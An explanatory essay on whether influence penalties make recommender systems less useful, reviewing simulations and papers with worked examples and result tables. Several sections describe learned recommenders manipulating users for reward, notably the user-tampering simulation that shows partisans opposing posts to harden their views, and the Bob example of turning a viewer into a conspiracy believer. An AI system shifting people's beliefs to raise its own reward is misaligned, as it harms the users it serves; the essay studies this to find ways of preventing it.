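# Do Penalties on Influencing Users Make Recommender Systems Less Useful?

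## What an influence penalty is and why a recommender might need one

A recommender is software that repeatedly selects items to show a user, such as films on a streaming service, posts in a social feed or products in an online shop. Companies commonly train recommenders to increase engagement, measured by signals such as clicks or watch time. The items people see also change what they believe and like, and since about 2020 some researchers have looked for ways to limit this change during training. One way is an influence penalty, which lowers a recommender's training score according to how far it shifts the user's beliefs and preferences. Critics argue that any penalty strong enough to prevent influence would also prevent useful recommendations.

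### The recommendation loop

A shopper looking for hiking boots sees twelve pairs on a shop's website. She clicks on one with a stiff sole, reads that stiff soles suit rocky ground, and starts checking the sole of every boot. The website records her click and shows more stiff-soled boots on the next page. A man watching political videos goes through the same loop, but it changes his opinions and mood.

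*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop formally. The recommender follows a policy, which is a rule that takes the history of everything shown and chosen so far and produces a slate, or list of items, at each step. The user picks an item from the slate, and the user state then changes, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the slate. The user state covers everything that affects how the person judges items, including beliefs, tastes and moods. The recommender never observes this state, only slates and choices. The user's tastes at step *t* are a list of numbers *u*, and an item is another list *x*. The engagement from that item is the product *u · x*, which is large when the item has a lot of what the user likes at that moment. Engagement is calculated the same way whether or not the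 user arrived with those tastes.

Some experimental evidence suggests that recommendations can change people's tastes. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants listened to music that came with a recommendation cue and rated each song from 1 to 9. The cues changed the ratings, particularly when participants trusted the system. Ratings within one experiment are weak evidence of lasting change, but they show that a recommendation can alter the judgement it was supposed to predict. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a recommender's output shapes behaviour, and that behaviour becomes training data for the next version of the model.

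### Why long-run training can reward changing the user

A myopic recommender is trained only on the immediate response to each recommendation. Many companies now train for the longer run, often with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to raise its total reward over many steps. For example, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports online tests at Pinterest that used rewards for what users do later as well as for the next click. The tests ran for three to four weeks on 1.5% of home-feed traffic.

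Once later clicks count toward a recommender's reward, that reward depends partly on the user's future tastes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, observed that a system that predicts clicks can become more accurate either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Some tastes also yield more reward than others. Carroll and colleagues (2022) gave two reasons: there may be more content for one taste than for another, and a strong taste produces more engagement than a weak one. An undecided viewer of political videos skips most of them, while a committed partisan will click on nearly anything from his own side. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that reinforcement learning "changes you in a way that makes you more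 predictable".

Changing someone usually costs clicks at the start, so the length of time over which the reward adds up matters a good deal. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy content until exposure turns him into a believer. The first such item scores −100 and each later one scores +100. Over two steps the scores cancel, and from the third step on the influence pays. They also prove a more general result for a simple class of models, in which the user has one original state and one altered state and cannot go back. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy makes the change. (Short periods are no cure. Clickbait raises the immediate response and costs the user's trust only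 afterwards, so a myopic recommender has a reason to show it.)

A theorem about optimal policies does not show what deployed systems do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a live video recommender whose developers assumed that today's recommendation affects the user's state tomorrow. One of their changes to the training increased watch time by 0.85%. But the developers never determined whether any of their gains came from that effect on users, and the survey attributes the gains to a change in which videos the system put forward.

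### The user-tampering simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) gave an early demonstration of this worry in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first circulated in 2021. They define user tampering as a recommender manipulating a person's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-run engagement. Their simulated recommender makes thirty recommendations to one user, each a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns one point per click, and its only information is how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked.

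The simulation has five users. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a post from either of the other sources. The "strong right" user is the mirror image, and two moderates and a centrist lie between them. Kasirzadeh and Evans then added one rule, loosely based on field studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's opinions. Centrists do not change, but whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking posts from their own side rises by a random factor, up to a maximum of 75%.

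The recommender learned through Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, and was tested in 10,000 episodes for each user. With left-wing users, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of an episode, and the responses revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely click. For the rest of the episode it showed left-wing posts, which the user now clicked far more often. Right-wing users got the reverse treatment, and the centrist got mostly centrist posts. The same pattern appeared with users the system had not encountered in training.

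If the strong left user stayed in his original state, 30 left-wing posts would bring about 12 clicks. Each right-wing post shown instead brings 0.3 fewer clicks on average, but once he reaches the ceiling, each left-wing post brings 0.35 more. Even if it took 16 right-wing posts to push him to the ceiling, the remaining 14 left-wing posts would still bring the total to just over 12.

The hardening effect was built into the simulation, so the result is evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm will find and use such an effect when it exists, but not that it exists in real viewers. The system was not rewarded for moving opinions, unlike the recommenders simulated in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), which were deliberately given an incentive to do so.

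Another result bears on how many clicks a recommender would lose if it were restrained from influencing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude one that recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The crude policy got a similar number of clicks, and they conclude that policies without tampering can do about as well. The comparison is not quite clean, though, because the crude policy also hardens its users' views a little by accident, since ten random posts include about three from the opposing side.

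### Influence, incentive, manipulation

Influence here means any difference between the user state under a policy and the user state under a stated baseline. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues make this precise. Their baseline is an inaction policy, which does nothing and represents the absence of the recommender. They compare the probability of each possible trajectory of the user state under the two policies, and the recommender influences the user if any of these probabilities differ. The definition covers both good and bad influence, so the boot website influences the shopper when she learns about soles.

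An incentive to influence exists when a policy scores better by changing the user state than by leaving it alone. Carey and colleagues look for such incentives in a causal diagram, where one is possible whenever a path runs from the recommender's decision through the user's opinion to the reward. Krueger and colleagues point out that an incentive may be present without the learning algorithm ever picking it up. Influence can also occur without an incentive, since a random feed changes people even though it has no objective. To tell whether a recommender is exploiting its effect on people, Kasirzadeh and Evans propose imagining a world where recommendations don't change preferences and asking whether the same training would have produced a different policy there.

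Manipulation is illegitimate influence, but people disagree about what makes influence illegitimate. Few would object to the lesson about soles, but many would object to a series of posts that serve only to harden a viewer's opinions to get more clicks later, even if the posts changed his opinions less than the lesson changed hers.

An influence penalty depends on its baseline, the course of the user's state against which influence is measured. The simplest baseline freezes the user's initial tastes and counts every departure from them as influence. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues called this very crude, because people often change their minds without any influence from software. Their ideal baseline was the path a person's tastes would take with access to all content and the capacity to weigh it. Since nobody can observe that path, they used the tastes a person would develop on a random feed.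 Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest that the right comparison varies with the setting and that for educational software it might be a human tutor. The choice of baseline can change how much of what the shopper learns about soles counts as influence. All of it counts if the baseline is her initial state, but if the baseline is a random page of boots, only the part she would not have picked up by browsing counts. If the comparison is with a competent shop assistant, none of it might count.

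### Three ways to restrain a recommender

With a weighted penalty, the recommender maximises *E − λD*, where *E* is engagement, *D* is the shift away from the baseline and *λ* is the penalty weight, the amount of engagement the system gives up to avoid one unit of shift. The 2022 version from Carroll and colleagues measures *D* in engagement too. For the items the user chose, *D* is the engagement they drew from the actual user minus the engagement they would have drawn from the baseline user. Suppose the political viewer now clicks on 75% of left-wing posts and his baseline self would have clicked on 40%. The shift is then 0.35 for each such post. A weight of 1 cancels the gain from hardening his views, and a weight of 0.2 leaves most of it.

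A hard constraint limits influence regardless of how much engagement the recommender could gain by exceeding the limit. The strictest one, which Carroll and colleagues examine in their 2024 comparison of objectives, allows only policies under which the user's state evolves exactly as it would if the recommender took no action. Kanwal and Tran propose a looser constraint on the distance between the user's expected preferences under the policy and under the baseline. This distance must stay below a ceiling at every step, and its sum over all steps must stay within a budget *B*.

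The remaining option is to change how the recommender is rewarded. Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding a feed for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the actual clicks. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this idea by computing the reward as though the protected part of the user state had followed its baseline, so a recommendation gets no credit for benefits that come from changing that part. In the tampering example, a left-wing post would still count as 0.4 of a click however partisan the viewer became, so the detour through right-wing posts would only reduce the reward. His opinions may still change. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change preferences from having an incentive to preserve them, and they often prefer the former because it leaves room for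 changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

### The dilemma

If every recommendation changes the user's beliefs or tastes at least a little, and the baseline is inaction, then a limit of zero appears to rule out recommending anything. So the designer raises the limit to some budget *B*. If useful help needs a shift of size *h* and manipulation needs a shift of size *m*, the limit allows the help and blocks the manipulation only when *h* ≤ *B* < *m*. This requires the manipulation to take a bigger shift than the help, which there is no general reason to expect. The boot shopper may go from no view about soles to a firm one in ten minutes, while a slight hardening of the political viewer's opinions may be enough to make him profitable. A limit loose enough to allow her website would then also allow his feed.

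The dilemma is less serious when a recommender can help users without changing them much, as when a website finds the exact boot a shopper described. It is also less serious when the baseline already includes some learning, which leaves room for more. Objectives that only remove the incentive to influence users avoid the first half of the dilemma because they don't cap influence, but for the same reason they are open to the second half.

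Researchers have taken four positions on influence penalties. The first is that the loss of usefulness from a penalty is acceptable. Its main support is a 2022 simulation in which Carroll and colleagues kept users much closer to their baseline tastes with a moderate loss of engagement. The second is that strict limits make a recommender useless, because in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues worked through in 2024, the only optimal policy under the strictest limit was to do nothing. The third is that mild restraints don't work. The evidence for this is a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues in which users' tastes kept drifting after the incentive to change them was gone. The fourth is that designers should limit the kind of influence instead of the amount. Kanwal and Tran, who think it implausible to prevent all influence, partly adopt this position by adding rules about false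 beliefs and later regret to their influence budget.

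## The case that a penalty costs little

The dilemma is most severe when a designer must set a single limit on influence for every recommendation. A weighted penalty instead counts influence against a recommendation, so the recommender can still change someone's tastes when the gain is large enough. Carroll and colleagues based their 2022 proposal on this idea. They argue that a company choosing a policy also chooses what will happen to its users' tastes, even if unknowingly. A recommender could completely overwrite a person's tastes and still score well on engagement as long as the person kept clicking.

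In their conference slides, Carroll and colleagues divide the work into monitoring, quantifying and optimising. Engineers predict how a new policy would change people, measure how far the predicted changes depart from changes they trust, and train the recommender to avoid those departures. The slides show the same group of readers ending up at different points on a scale from dry journalism to sensationalised news, depending on the recommender.

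*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier version of the work, rejects the simpler remedy of making every recommender myopic, because myopic systems also shift tastes in undesirable ways and because myopia would limit what the system can do. A recommender that plans ahead could, for instance, introduce a difficult subject in stages.

### Predicting a shift before launch

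A platform has records of what it showed people and what they picked, but no records of their tastes. The method therefore trains a neural network to read a user's history and output a range of likely tastes for the next step. A fixed formula, called the choice model, uses those tastes and the next slate to calculate the probability that the user will pick each item. Training compares these probabilities with the item the user picked, so the network learns to guess tastes that would explain the choices.

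To forecast the effects of an unlaunched policy, the engineers run a loop. The policy produces a slate, the user model draws a choice, and the program adds both to the history before the next slate. Averaging many runs gives an estimate of how the policy would change people. Earlier simulations, including the one on user tampering, used hand-written rules for how people change. Here the network learns those rules from data, and only the choice model is written by hand.

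The choice model matters a lot, though. A man who clicks on football nine times out of ten may love football, or he may like it slightly more than everything else and choose very consistently. Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model because they consider it too difficult to infer tastes from clicks without one. When they deliberately made the model somewhat wrong, their predictions stayed close to the best possible ones, but larger errors made the results worse. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less accurately, which engineers could check on real data, although they have no similar check on the tastes themselves.

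Another problem is that earlier recommenders have already shaped a platform's present users. A forecast starting from today would treat a hardened partisan's current opinions as his starting point. So the method also estimates a person's original tastes from later choices, then predicts how those tastes would have changed under a different policy. The penalty relies on this step because it compares each user with the same user on another feed. In the tests, the step was somewhat less accurate than plain forecasting.

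### The trusted courses and the distance from them

Carroll and colleagues list two "safe shifts", courses a person's tastes might take that they are fairly willing to trust. They treat a large departure from both as a warning, rather than trying to define a bad shift. The safe shifts are the baselines already described: the person's initial tastes, and the tastes the person would develop on a random feed.

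Neither is convincing alone. A recommender judged only by initial tastes would be rewarded for keeping people from changing, which the paper says its authors don't want. The random feed allows change and takes the choice of items away from the recommender, but people still adapt to what they see on it. It also doesn't show how they would have changed without the app, since they would have spent that time on other things.

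Written out in full, the distance from a trusted course is:

*D = Σ E[ x · u(policy) − x · u(trusted) ]*

Here *x* is the item the user picks under the policy, *u(policy)* is her tastes at that moment, and *u(trusted)* is the tastes she would have had on the trusted course. *E[ ]* is the average over random outcomes, and the sum runs over all steps.

This distance is unusual because it measures a change of taste only through the items the person goes on to choose. A recommender that put a man off opera and never showed him opera again would therefore add nothing to *D*. *D* can also be negative, which counts in the policy's favour. This can happen when someone's tastes have moved away from what the feed contains, because the items then suit their trusted preferences better than their present ones.

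### How the penalty becomes three scores

Let *E* be engagement judged by the user's current tastes, *E₀* the same items judged by her initial tastes, and *Eᵣ* the same items judged by the tastes she would have on a random feed. The two distances are then *E − E₀* and *E − Eᵣ*. With a penalty weight for each, the recommender maximises

*E − λ₁(E − E₀) − λ₂(E − Eᵣ) = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)E + λ₁E₀ + λ₂Eᵣ*

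As long as the two weights add up to less than 1, dividing everything by *1 − λ₁ − λ₂* doesn't change which policy comes out best. The result is

*E + w₁E₀ + w₂Eᵣ*, where *w₁ = λ₁ / (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)* and *w₂ = λ₂ / (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)*.

So the penalised recommender has to please three versions of the same person: the one using the app now, the one who first opened it, and the one who would have emerged from a random feed. Carroll and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight in their experiments, which corresponds to a penalty weight of one third on each distance. If the two penalty weights add up to exactly 1, the person's current tastes drop out altogether. Above 1, the recommender loses points for pleasing her as she is now. (Whether any weight can stop harmful influence without also stopping help is a separate question.)

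The paper presents the sum as a hedge. Nobody knows the right value of a change in taste, so the recommender should do reasonably well under several plausible ones.

### The simulated users

The researchers tested whether the method recovers people's tastes on simulated users, whose tastes they already knew. Every taste and every item is a direction on a circle, and the engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's taste. An item that points the same way as the taste gives an engagement of 1, one at a right angle gives 0, and one that points the opposite way gives −1. Users' tastes start at around 130°, with a spread of 20°, and the available content covers the circle evenly.

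Users pick items partly at random, favouring those that suit them and those that are common in the slate. How consistently they pick depends on where their tastes lie. A predictability setting in the choice model has a small peak of 1 at 80° and a larger one of 4 at 270°. These peaks are the simulation's attractor points, since a recommender gets more engagement from users whose tastes lie there. On an evenly mixed feed, the formula gives an average engagement per pick of about 0.45 for a user at 80° and 0.86 for one at 270°.

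The rule for how the simulated user's tastes change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step she leans towards tastes that would make her expected future feed more enjoyable, but gives most weight to the tastes she already has. She expects future feeds to look like the most common items in her current one, so a feed full of 270° content shifts her tastes towards 270°.

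The researchers had 10,000 histories from this population, each ten steps long. They trained the user model on 7,500 and used the rest to check it. In half of the histories, the recommender switched at random between slates that each concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix 80% of the time. These records helped the method because they included many feeds close to the random feed used as a baseline. A real platform has probably shown people far fewer such feeds.

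Carroll and colleagues then trained myopic and long-horizon recommenders, each with and without the penalty. The long-horizon recommender's reward adds up over all the steps. Without the penalty, it drew users away from their initial tastes and gathered them in one region of the circle, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. On a random feed, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other attractor, at 80°. A user who ends up at 270° is 140° from the typical starting point. Her new favourite items would score about −0.77 by those initial tastes and about −0.98 by the tastes of someone who had drifted to 80°.

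### How much engagement the penalty cost

The main results come from recommenders that trained directly on the simulated population and had access to the true rules for how users' tastes change. Each figure is a total over a user's whole history, averaged over 1,000 histories.

| Recommender | Engagement by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
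| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty clearly changed what the long-horizon recommender did. Judged by the tastes users started with, its score rose from −0.08, or almost no net value, to 6.21.

Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, which is hard to accept if they are comparing the penalised system with the unpenalised long-horizon one. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28 in that comparison, or by about 30%, whereas the developers of the live video service mentioned earlier thought a gain of 0.85% in watch time worth reporting. The loss is about 8% when compared with the unpenalised myopic recommender, which scored 5.71.

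A company that already trains for long-run engagement would face roughly the larger figure, and a company that trains only on the next click would face the smaller one. But neither figure measures how much useful recommendation the penalty removed. Part of the 7.49 came from moving people to a place on the circle where they choose more predictably, and the penalty is meant to remove that part. The myopic recommender's 5.71 includes some of the same kind of gain, because that recommender moved people in the same direction.

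The table has no row for a random feed, but the choice model allows a rough estimate of how much a recommender adds. A user near 80° gets about 0.45 per pick from an even mix, or about 4.5 over ten picks. If the test runs were as long as the ten-step records, the penalised long-horizon recommender got around a sixth more engagement than a random feed would, and the unpenalised one around two thirds more. On this estimate, the penalty removed most of the extra engagement that recommending brings, though an unknown share of that extra engagement came from shifting users' tastes. The penalised system looks better when judged by users' initial tastes, where its 6.21 is well above anything a random feed could get from users who stay in that part of the circle.

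The myopic recommender did better with the penalty than without it on every score, and its engagement rose by about 9%. This is possible because a myopic system optimises only for the next click, which needn't produce the most clicks over ten steps. But this result shouldn't be given much weight. Carroll and colleagues call the behaviour of these myopic systems somewhat arbitrary, since the systems optimise the penalised score only one step ahead.

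The last column, which sums the three scores, is the most striking and needs the most careful interpretation. By this measure, the unpenalised long-horizon policy did 35% worse than the myopic one, which in turn did 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon policy. But the penalised policy was trained to maximise this sum, so its high total shows that the training worked, and would do so even if the sum were a poor measure of what is good for people. The researchers also judged from plots that users' tastes ended up closer to the trusted courses under the penalised policy, but that comparison uses the same baselines. An independent test would need a standard that played no part in training, such as whether people later said they were glad of what they had watched.

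The ranking doesn't depend much on the equal weights. Suppose current engagement has a weight of 1, and the scores based on a person's earlier tastes and random-feed tastes each have a weight of *w*. The penalised long-horizon policy then ranks above the unpenalised one when *w* is more than about 0.18.

The table also suggests that the penalised recommender kept its score up by catering to users' initial tastes, even though those tastes had drifted somewhat. Its items earned 5.28 when judged by users' changed tastes and 6.21 by their initial ones, so the distance from initial tastes was −0.93. This carried little risk for the recommender in the simulation, because users had to pick something from every slate and could not leave. A real person whose music service keeps playing last year's favourites can cancel the subscription. But people could also leave a recommender that wore them out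 with sensational content, so the simulation could overstate or understate how much the penalty reduces usefulness.

### Results with a learned user model

A company does not know the true rules for how its users change, so it would have to both train and evaluate the recommender with the learned user model. Carroll and colleagues also tested this approach, and the true scores of the resulting long-horizon recommenders can be compared with the scores the model predicted.

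| Score | No penalty: true | No penalty: predicted | Penalty: true | Penalty: predicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Engagement by current tastes | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| By initial tastes | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| By random-feed tastes | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training on simulated choices instead of the experiment's real population lowered the penalised recommender's true sum only slightly, from 16.05 to 15.52. The measured loss of engagement from the penalty shrank to about 14%, mainly because the unpenalised recommender got worse at raising engagement. The unpenalised recommender did not influence users any less, though, and the items they chose scored even lower than before by their initial tastes and by their random-feed tastes.

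The predictions were least reliable for the unpenalised recommender, the policy that was most important to detect. The model predicted a sum of 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36, and a positive score by random-feed tastes when the true score was negative. It made the same error for the unpenalised recommender that had trained on the true rules, predicting a score of 2.05 when the true score was −1.09.

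The paper answers that the predicted scores still rank the policies correctly, and for the comparison that matters they do. Both penalised policies did far better than both unpenalised ones in the true and the predicted scores. The two penalised policies swapped places, but they were close together. An engineer could use such a model to choose between two very different recommenders. Approving any policy whose predicted shift falls below a fixed threshold would be much less safe, because the errors make a harmful policy look milder than it is.

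These results all depend on simulated users that the researchers designed themselves, a limitation they acknowledge. They set up the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift tastes, which may not happen in every real setting. They expect real people to change in more complicated ways, through beliefs about the world as well as beliefs about what the feed will contain, and learning those patterns might take much more data. They also note that "preferences" in the model means whatever explains a user's next choice, which may be quite different from that person's long-term preferences.

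### The listener who comes to love jazz

The simulation could not have measured the loss to users when a penalty blocks changes they would welcome, because its users have no opinion about which tastes they would be glad to acquire. A small invented example shows what happens when a change is welcome.

Suppose a listener values each pop song at 0.6 and each jazz track at 0.1. Over a few weeks, a music service introduces her to jazz, starting with records close to what she knows. She comes to value each jazz track at 0.9, still values each pop song at 0.6, and is glad of the change. With a random feed, which would play jazz only occasionally, the value she places on a jazz track would have risen only to 0.2.

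With equal weights, the penalised recommender adds up the three scores for a typical track after the change:

- A jazz track earns 0.9 by her current tastes, 0.1 by her initial tastes and 0.2 by her random-feed tastes, which makes 1.2.
- A pop song earns 0.6 by all three, which makes 1.8.

The recommender therefore scores best by playing pop and never introducing her to jazz, even though she would have enjoyed each jazz track 50% more. The early weeks, when she still got very little from jazz, would also count against introducing it. Jazz scores higher only if each trusted score has less than a third of the weight of current engagement. The result would be the same for conspiracy videos with the same numbers, because the formula has no term for whether a change is welcome.

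Carroll and colleagues anticipate cases like this. They write that no list of trusted shifts will be complete, so the method will "conservatively penalize policies that might in reality be safe". They consider this acceptable when nobody can say in general which shifts are good. Their argument is more persuasive for testing a policy than for training one. An analyst who sees a large departure during testing has a reason to investigate, and might find that many users are happy listening to jazz. During training nobody investigates, so the recommender learns to avoid the change.

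The method works with a family of trusted courses, so a service could also add new ones, such as the course of a listener who has asked to learn about jazz. This would help listeners who ask, but not a listener who has no idea that she would like jazz. She would have no reason to complain and would keep listening to pop, so the service would have trouble finding the loss in its records.

### What later work has tested with real people

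In *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose an unfamiliar genre, then recommended 120 songs to them in six rounds. One group got songs from the new genre straight away. Two other groups started with songs close to what they already liked and moved towards the new genre step by step. For one of these groups, the system adjusted the route based on their feedback. At the end, people in the gradual groups rated their affinity for the new genre at 4.87 out of 7 on average, against 1.94 for those who had started with it. They also liked about 45 of the songs, against 14.

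The sizes of these effects are very uncertain, because only 21 people finished the study, six of them in the group that jumped, and some of the participants worked for a music video platform. But the study is a real counterpart to the jazz case. A penalty tied to initial tastes would fall more heavily on the gradual method, because it succeeded in shifting tastes, than on the abrupt method, which left people uninterested. A larger and longer study also found a change that many people would call welcome. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro and Gómez (2022) gave 110 people daily recommendations of electronic music for 12 weeks. The participants had not particularly known or liked the genre, and they became more open to listening to it.

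Tastes don't always change so easily. *More of the Same?*, by Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, tested two news feeds on 166 people. One feed showed mostly articles similar to those a reader had saved, and the other showed mostly dissimilar ones. Readers stated which of 12 topics they liked at the start and again 48 hours later, and their answers showed no significant change. Two sessions are a very short test, and a like or dislike for a whole topic is a coarse measure. But if news tastes do change this slowly, a penalty on influencing them would be small in the short run, so it would do little to reduce the recommender's usefulness or to prevent influence.

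Recommendations can also change what people believe about particular items. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment on the film site MovieLens and asked users what they believed about films they had not seen. Recommendations changed those beliefs, and the beliefs helped explain what users later watched. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users have beliefs only about what future feeds will contain. A user model trained on real clicks might misclassify learning that a film is good as a change in taste, and the recommender would then be penalized for informing the user.

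Even if a forecast made before launch is accurate at first, it could go out of date as the platform retrains its recommender. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a large randomised field experiment in which a temporary campaign for a social purpose changed what people watched. The recommender learned from the changed behaviour, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign had ended. Carroll and colleagues' forecasting loop does not account for this kind of retraining, because it keeps the new policy fixed while the simulated users change.

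Other work supports the claim that a recommender can be restrained with little loss of performance, although it studies a different restraint. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, propose requiring a platform's feed to carry informational content similar to that of a baseline feed, such as posts in chronological order. They show in theory that this need not reduce performance much. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) had already identified conditions under which a platform can comply with such a rule without losing performance. Both papers limit how far the feed departs from a baseline, whereas Carroll and colleagues penalise how far the person departs from one. Two similar feeds could still affect someone differently.

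Facebook (2021) reported that overall engagement rose by 2% when its live video recommender gave a lower rank to videos with borderline nudity for users who kept seeing a lot of them. This is useful evidence that a restriction can raise engagement. However, the restriction covered one category of content that the company had already decided to discourage, and the system did not have to estimate anyone's tastes.

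Simulations have become more lifelike. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models play film viewers. When the recommender offered 50 of these simulated viewers only action and horror films, they gradually rated those genres higher, particularly after 20 pages of recommendations, and tended to rate very different genres lower. A population like this would be a harder test for the penalty than points on a circle, because nobody has written down a rule for how its tastes change. None of these studies trained a recommender with the penalty, and nobody appears to have published a trial of it on real users, so the figures of 30% and 8% still come from the original simulation.

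## The case that strict limits leave nothing useful to do

A designer who wants a guarantee against unwanted influence needs something stricter than a weighted penalty. Carroll and colleagues, including three of the four people behind the 2022 penalty, looked for such a guarantee in a 2024 paper that compared eight objectives for a system whose users can change. Six of the objectives can lead the system to influence people in ways they might well object to. The other two avoid most of this influence, but usually because they leave the system with nothing to do.

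### A model in which the user's scores can change

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a single reward function, a formula that scores every outcome and never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state the user might be in. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- the states of the outside world, *s*
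- the user states, *θ*
- the actions the system can take, *a*
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next *s* and *θ*, given the current ones and the action
- a score *R(θ, a)*, which a person in state *θ* would give to action *a* (in general it can also depend on *s*)

The scores are the unusual part, because a person in one state can score what the system does when she is in another. For example, a woman on a diet has an opinion about whether a delivery app should offer her cake at midnight, but she may think differently at midnight.

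A version of the user is reachable if at least one policy could produce it. Often no single policy gets the highest score from every reachable version. The designer then has to decide which versions' scores count, and each of the eight objectives reflects a different decision.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The paper's main example is Bob. At each step the system can show him a conspiracy video, which makes him a believer at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. His scores are as follows.

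| | Show a conspiracy video | Do nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Bob the believer | +100 | −100 |

Bob originally wants the system never to show him these videos, even if he were to become a believer, but as a believer he wants it always to show them, even if he were to stop believing. The totals over ten steps therefore depend entirely on whether we score them by his original preferences or by the believer's.

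| Who scores the ten steps | A video every time | Nothing every time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Original Bob throughout | −1,000 | 100 |
| The believer throughout | 1,000 | −1,000 |

A recommender trained on long-run engagement in effect uses the top row, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time objective, and maximizing it here means turning Bob into a believer.

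A defender of the real-time objective could reply that Bob ends up 700 points better off, so the influence did him good. If original Bob minded more than that, he should have given the first video a lower score. Over ten steps, any score below −800 would have protected him. But the believer could then raise his own scores, and the two would keep adjusting their scores forever. Adding the scores also means counting a point from one Bob the same as a point from the other, which philosophers and economists dispute.

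The influence in an example from the paper's appendix is harder to defend. A user scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. She therefore prefers to be left alone both before and after being influenced. Yet over ten steps, the best real-time policy influences her nine times against that preference and earns 185 points, while always leaving her alone would earn 50.

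### Changing whose scores count

Scoring everything by the user's final state makes matters worse. Under this objective, influencing Bob is optimal even if there is only one step, because he becomes a believer who scores that step at +100, whereas if left alone he scores it at +10.

Scoring everything by the user's initial state protects the original Bob. But if Bob is already a believer when he arrives, the system keeps showing him videos, and it would convert him back if he lost his belief by chance. This objective also doesn't always preserve the user's initial tastes. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy, and he won't pursue it unless his AI assistant motivates him. The assistant should encourage him, according to his initial scores. If it does, he becomes a poet, dislikes it, and scores each step at −10.

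Another objective scores each step by the state the user would have been in at that time if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural shifts objective, and they class both the 2022 penalty and the proposal from Farquhar and colleagues under it. An assistant following this objective gives Derek the same bad advice, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Three of the people who proposed the penalty therefore now list it among the approaches that can still lead to undesirable influence.

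Under a myopic objective, the system does not influence original Bob, but it keeps giving Bob the believer content that fits his beliefs. A designer can also pick one version of the user, such as a calm and well-informed one, and use that version's scores throughout. This works if the designer picks well, but it leaves the designer to decide which version should count.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. The table's recommendations for Bob assume at least three steps.

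| Objective | Whose scores count | Recommendation for Bob | Errs towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user at each step | Videos | Influence |
| Final | The user at the end | Videos | Influence |
| Initial | The user at the start | Nothing, or videos if he starts as a believer | Influence |
| Natural shifts | The user as he would be under inaction | Nothing | Influence |
| Myopic | The user now, for one step only | Nothing, or videos once he is a believer | Influence |
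| Privileged | One version the designer picks | Depends on the version | Influence |
| Constrained real-time | The user at each step, with no influence allowed | Nothing | Inaction |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable version, each with a veto | Nothing | Inaction |

### The strict constraint

The constrained real-time objective lets the system earn as high a real-time total as it can, provided that:

*P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)*

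The sequence *θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …* is the user's state at every step, so the constraint forbids any influence on that state, compared with what would happen if the recommender took no action. A user may still change for outside reasons, such as a new job or a friend's advice, as long as the recommender does not make those changes more or less likely.

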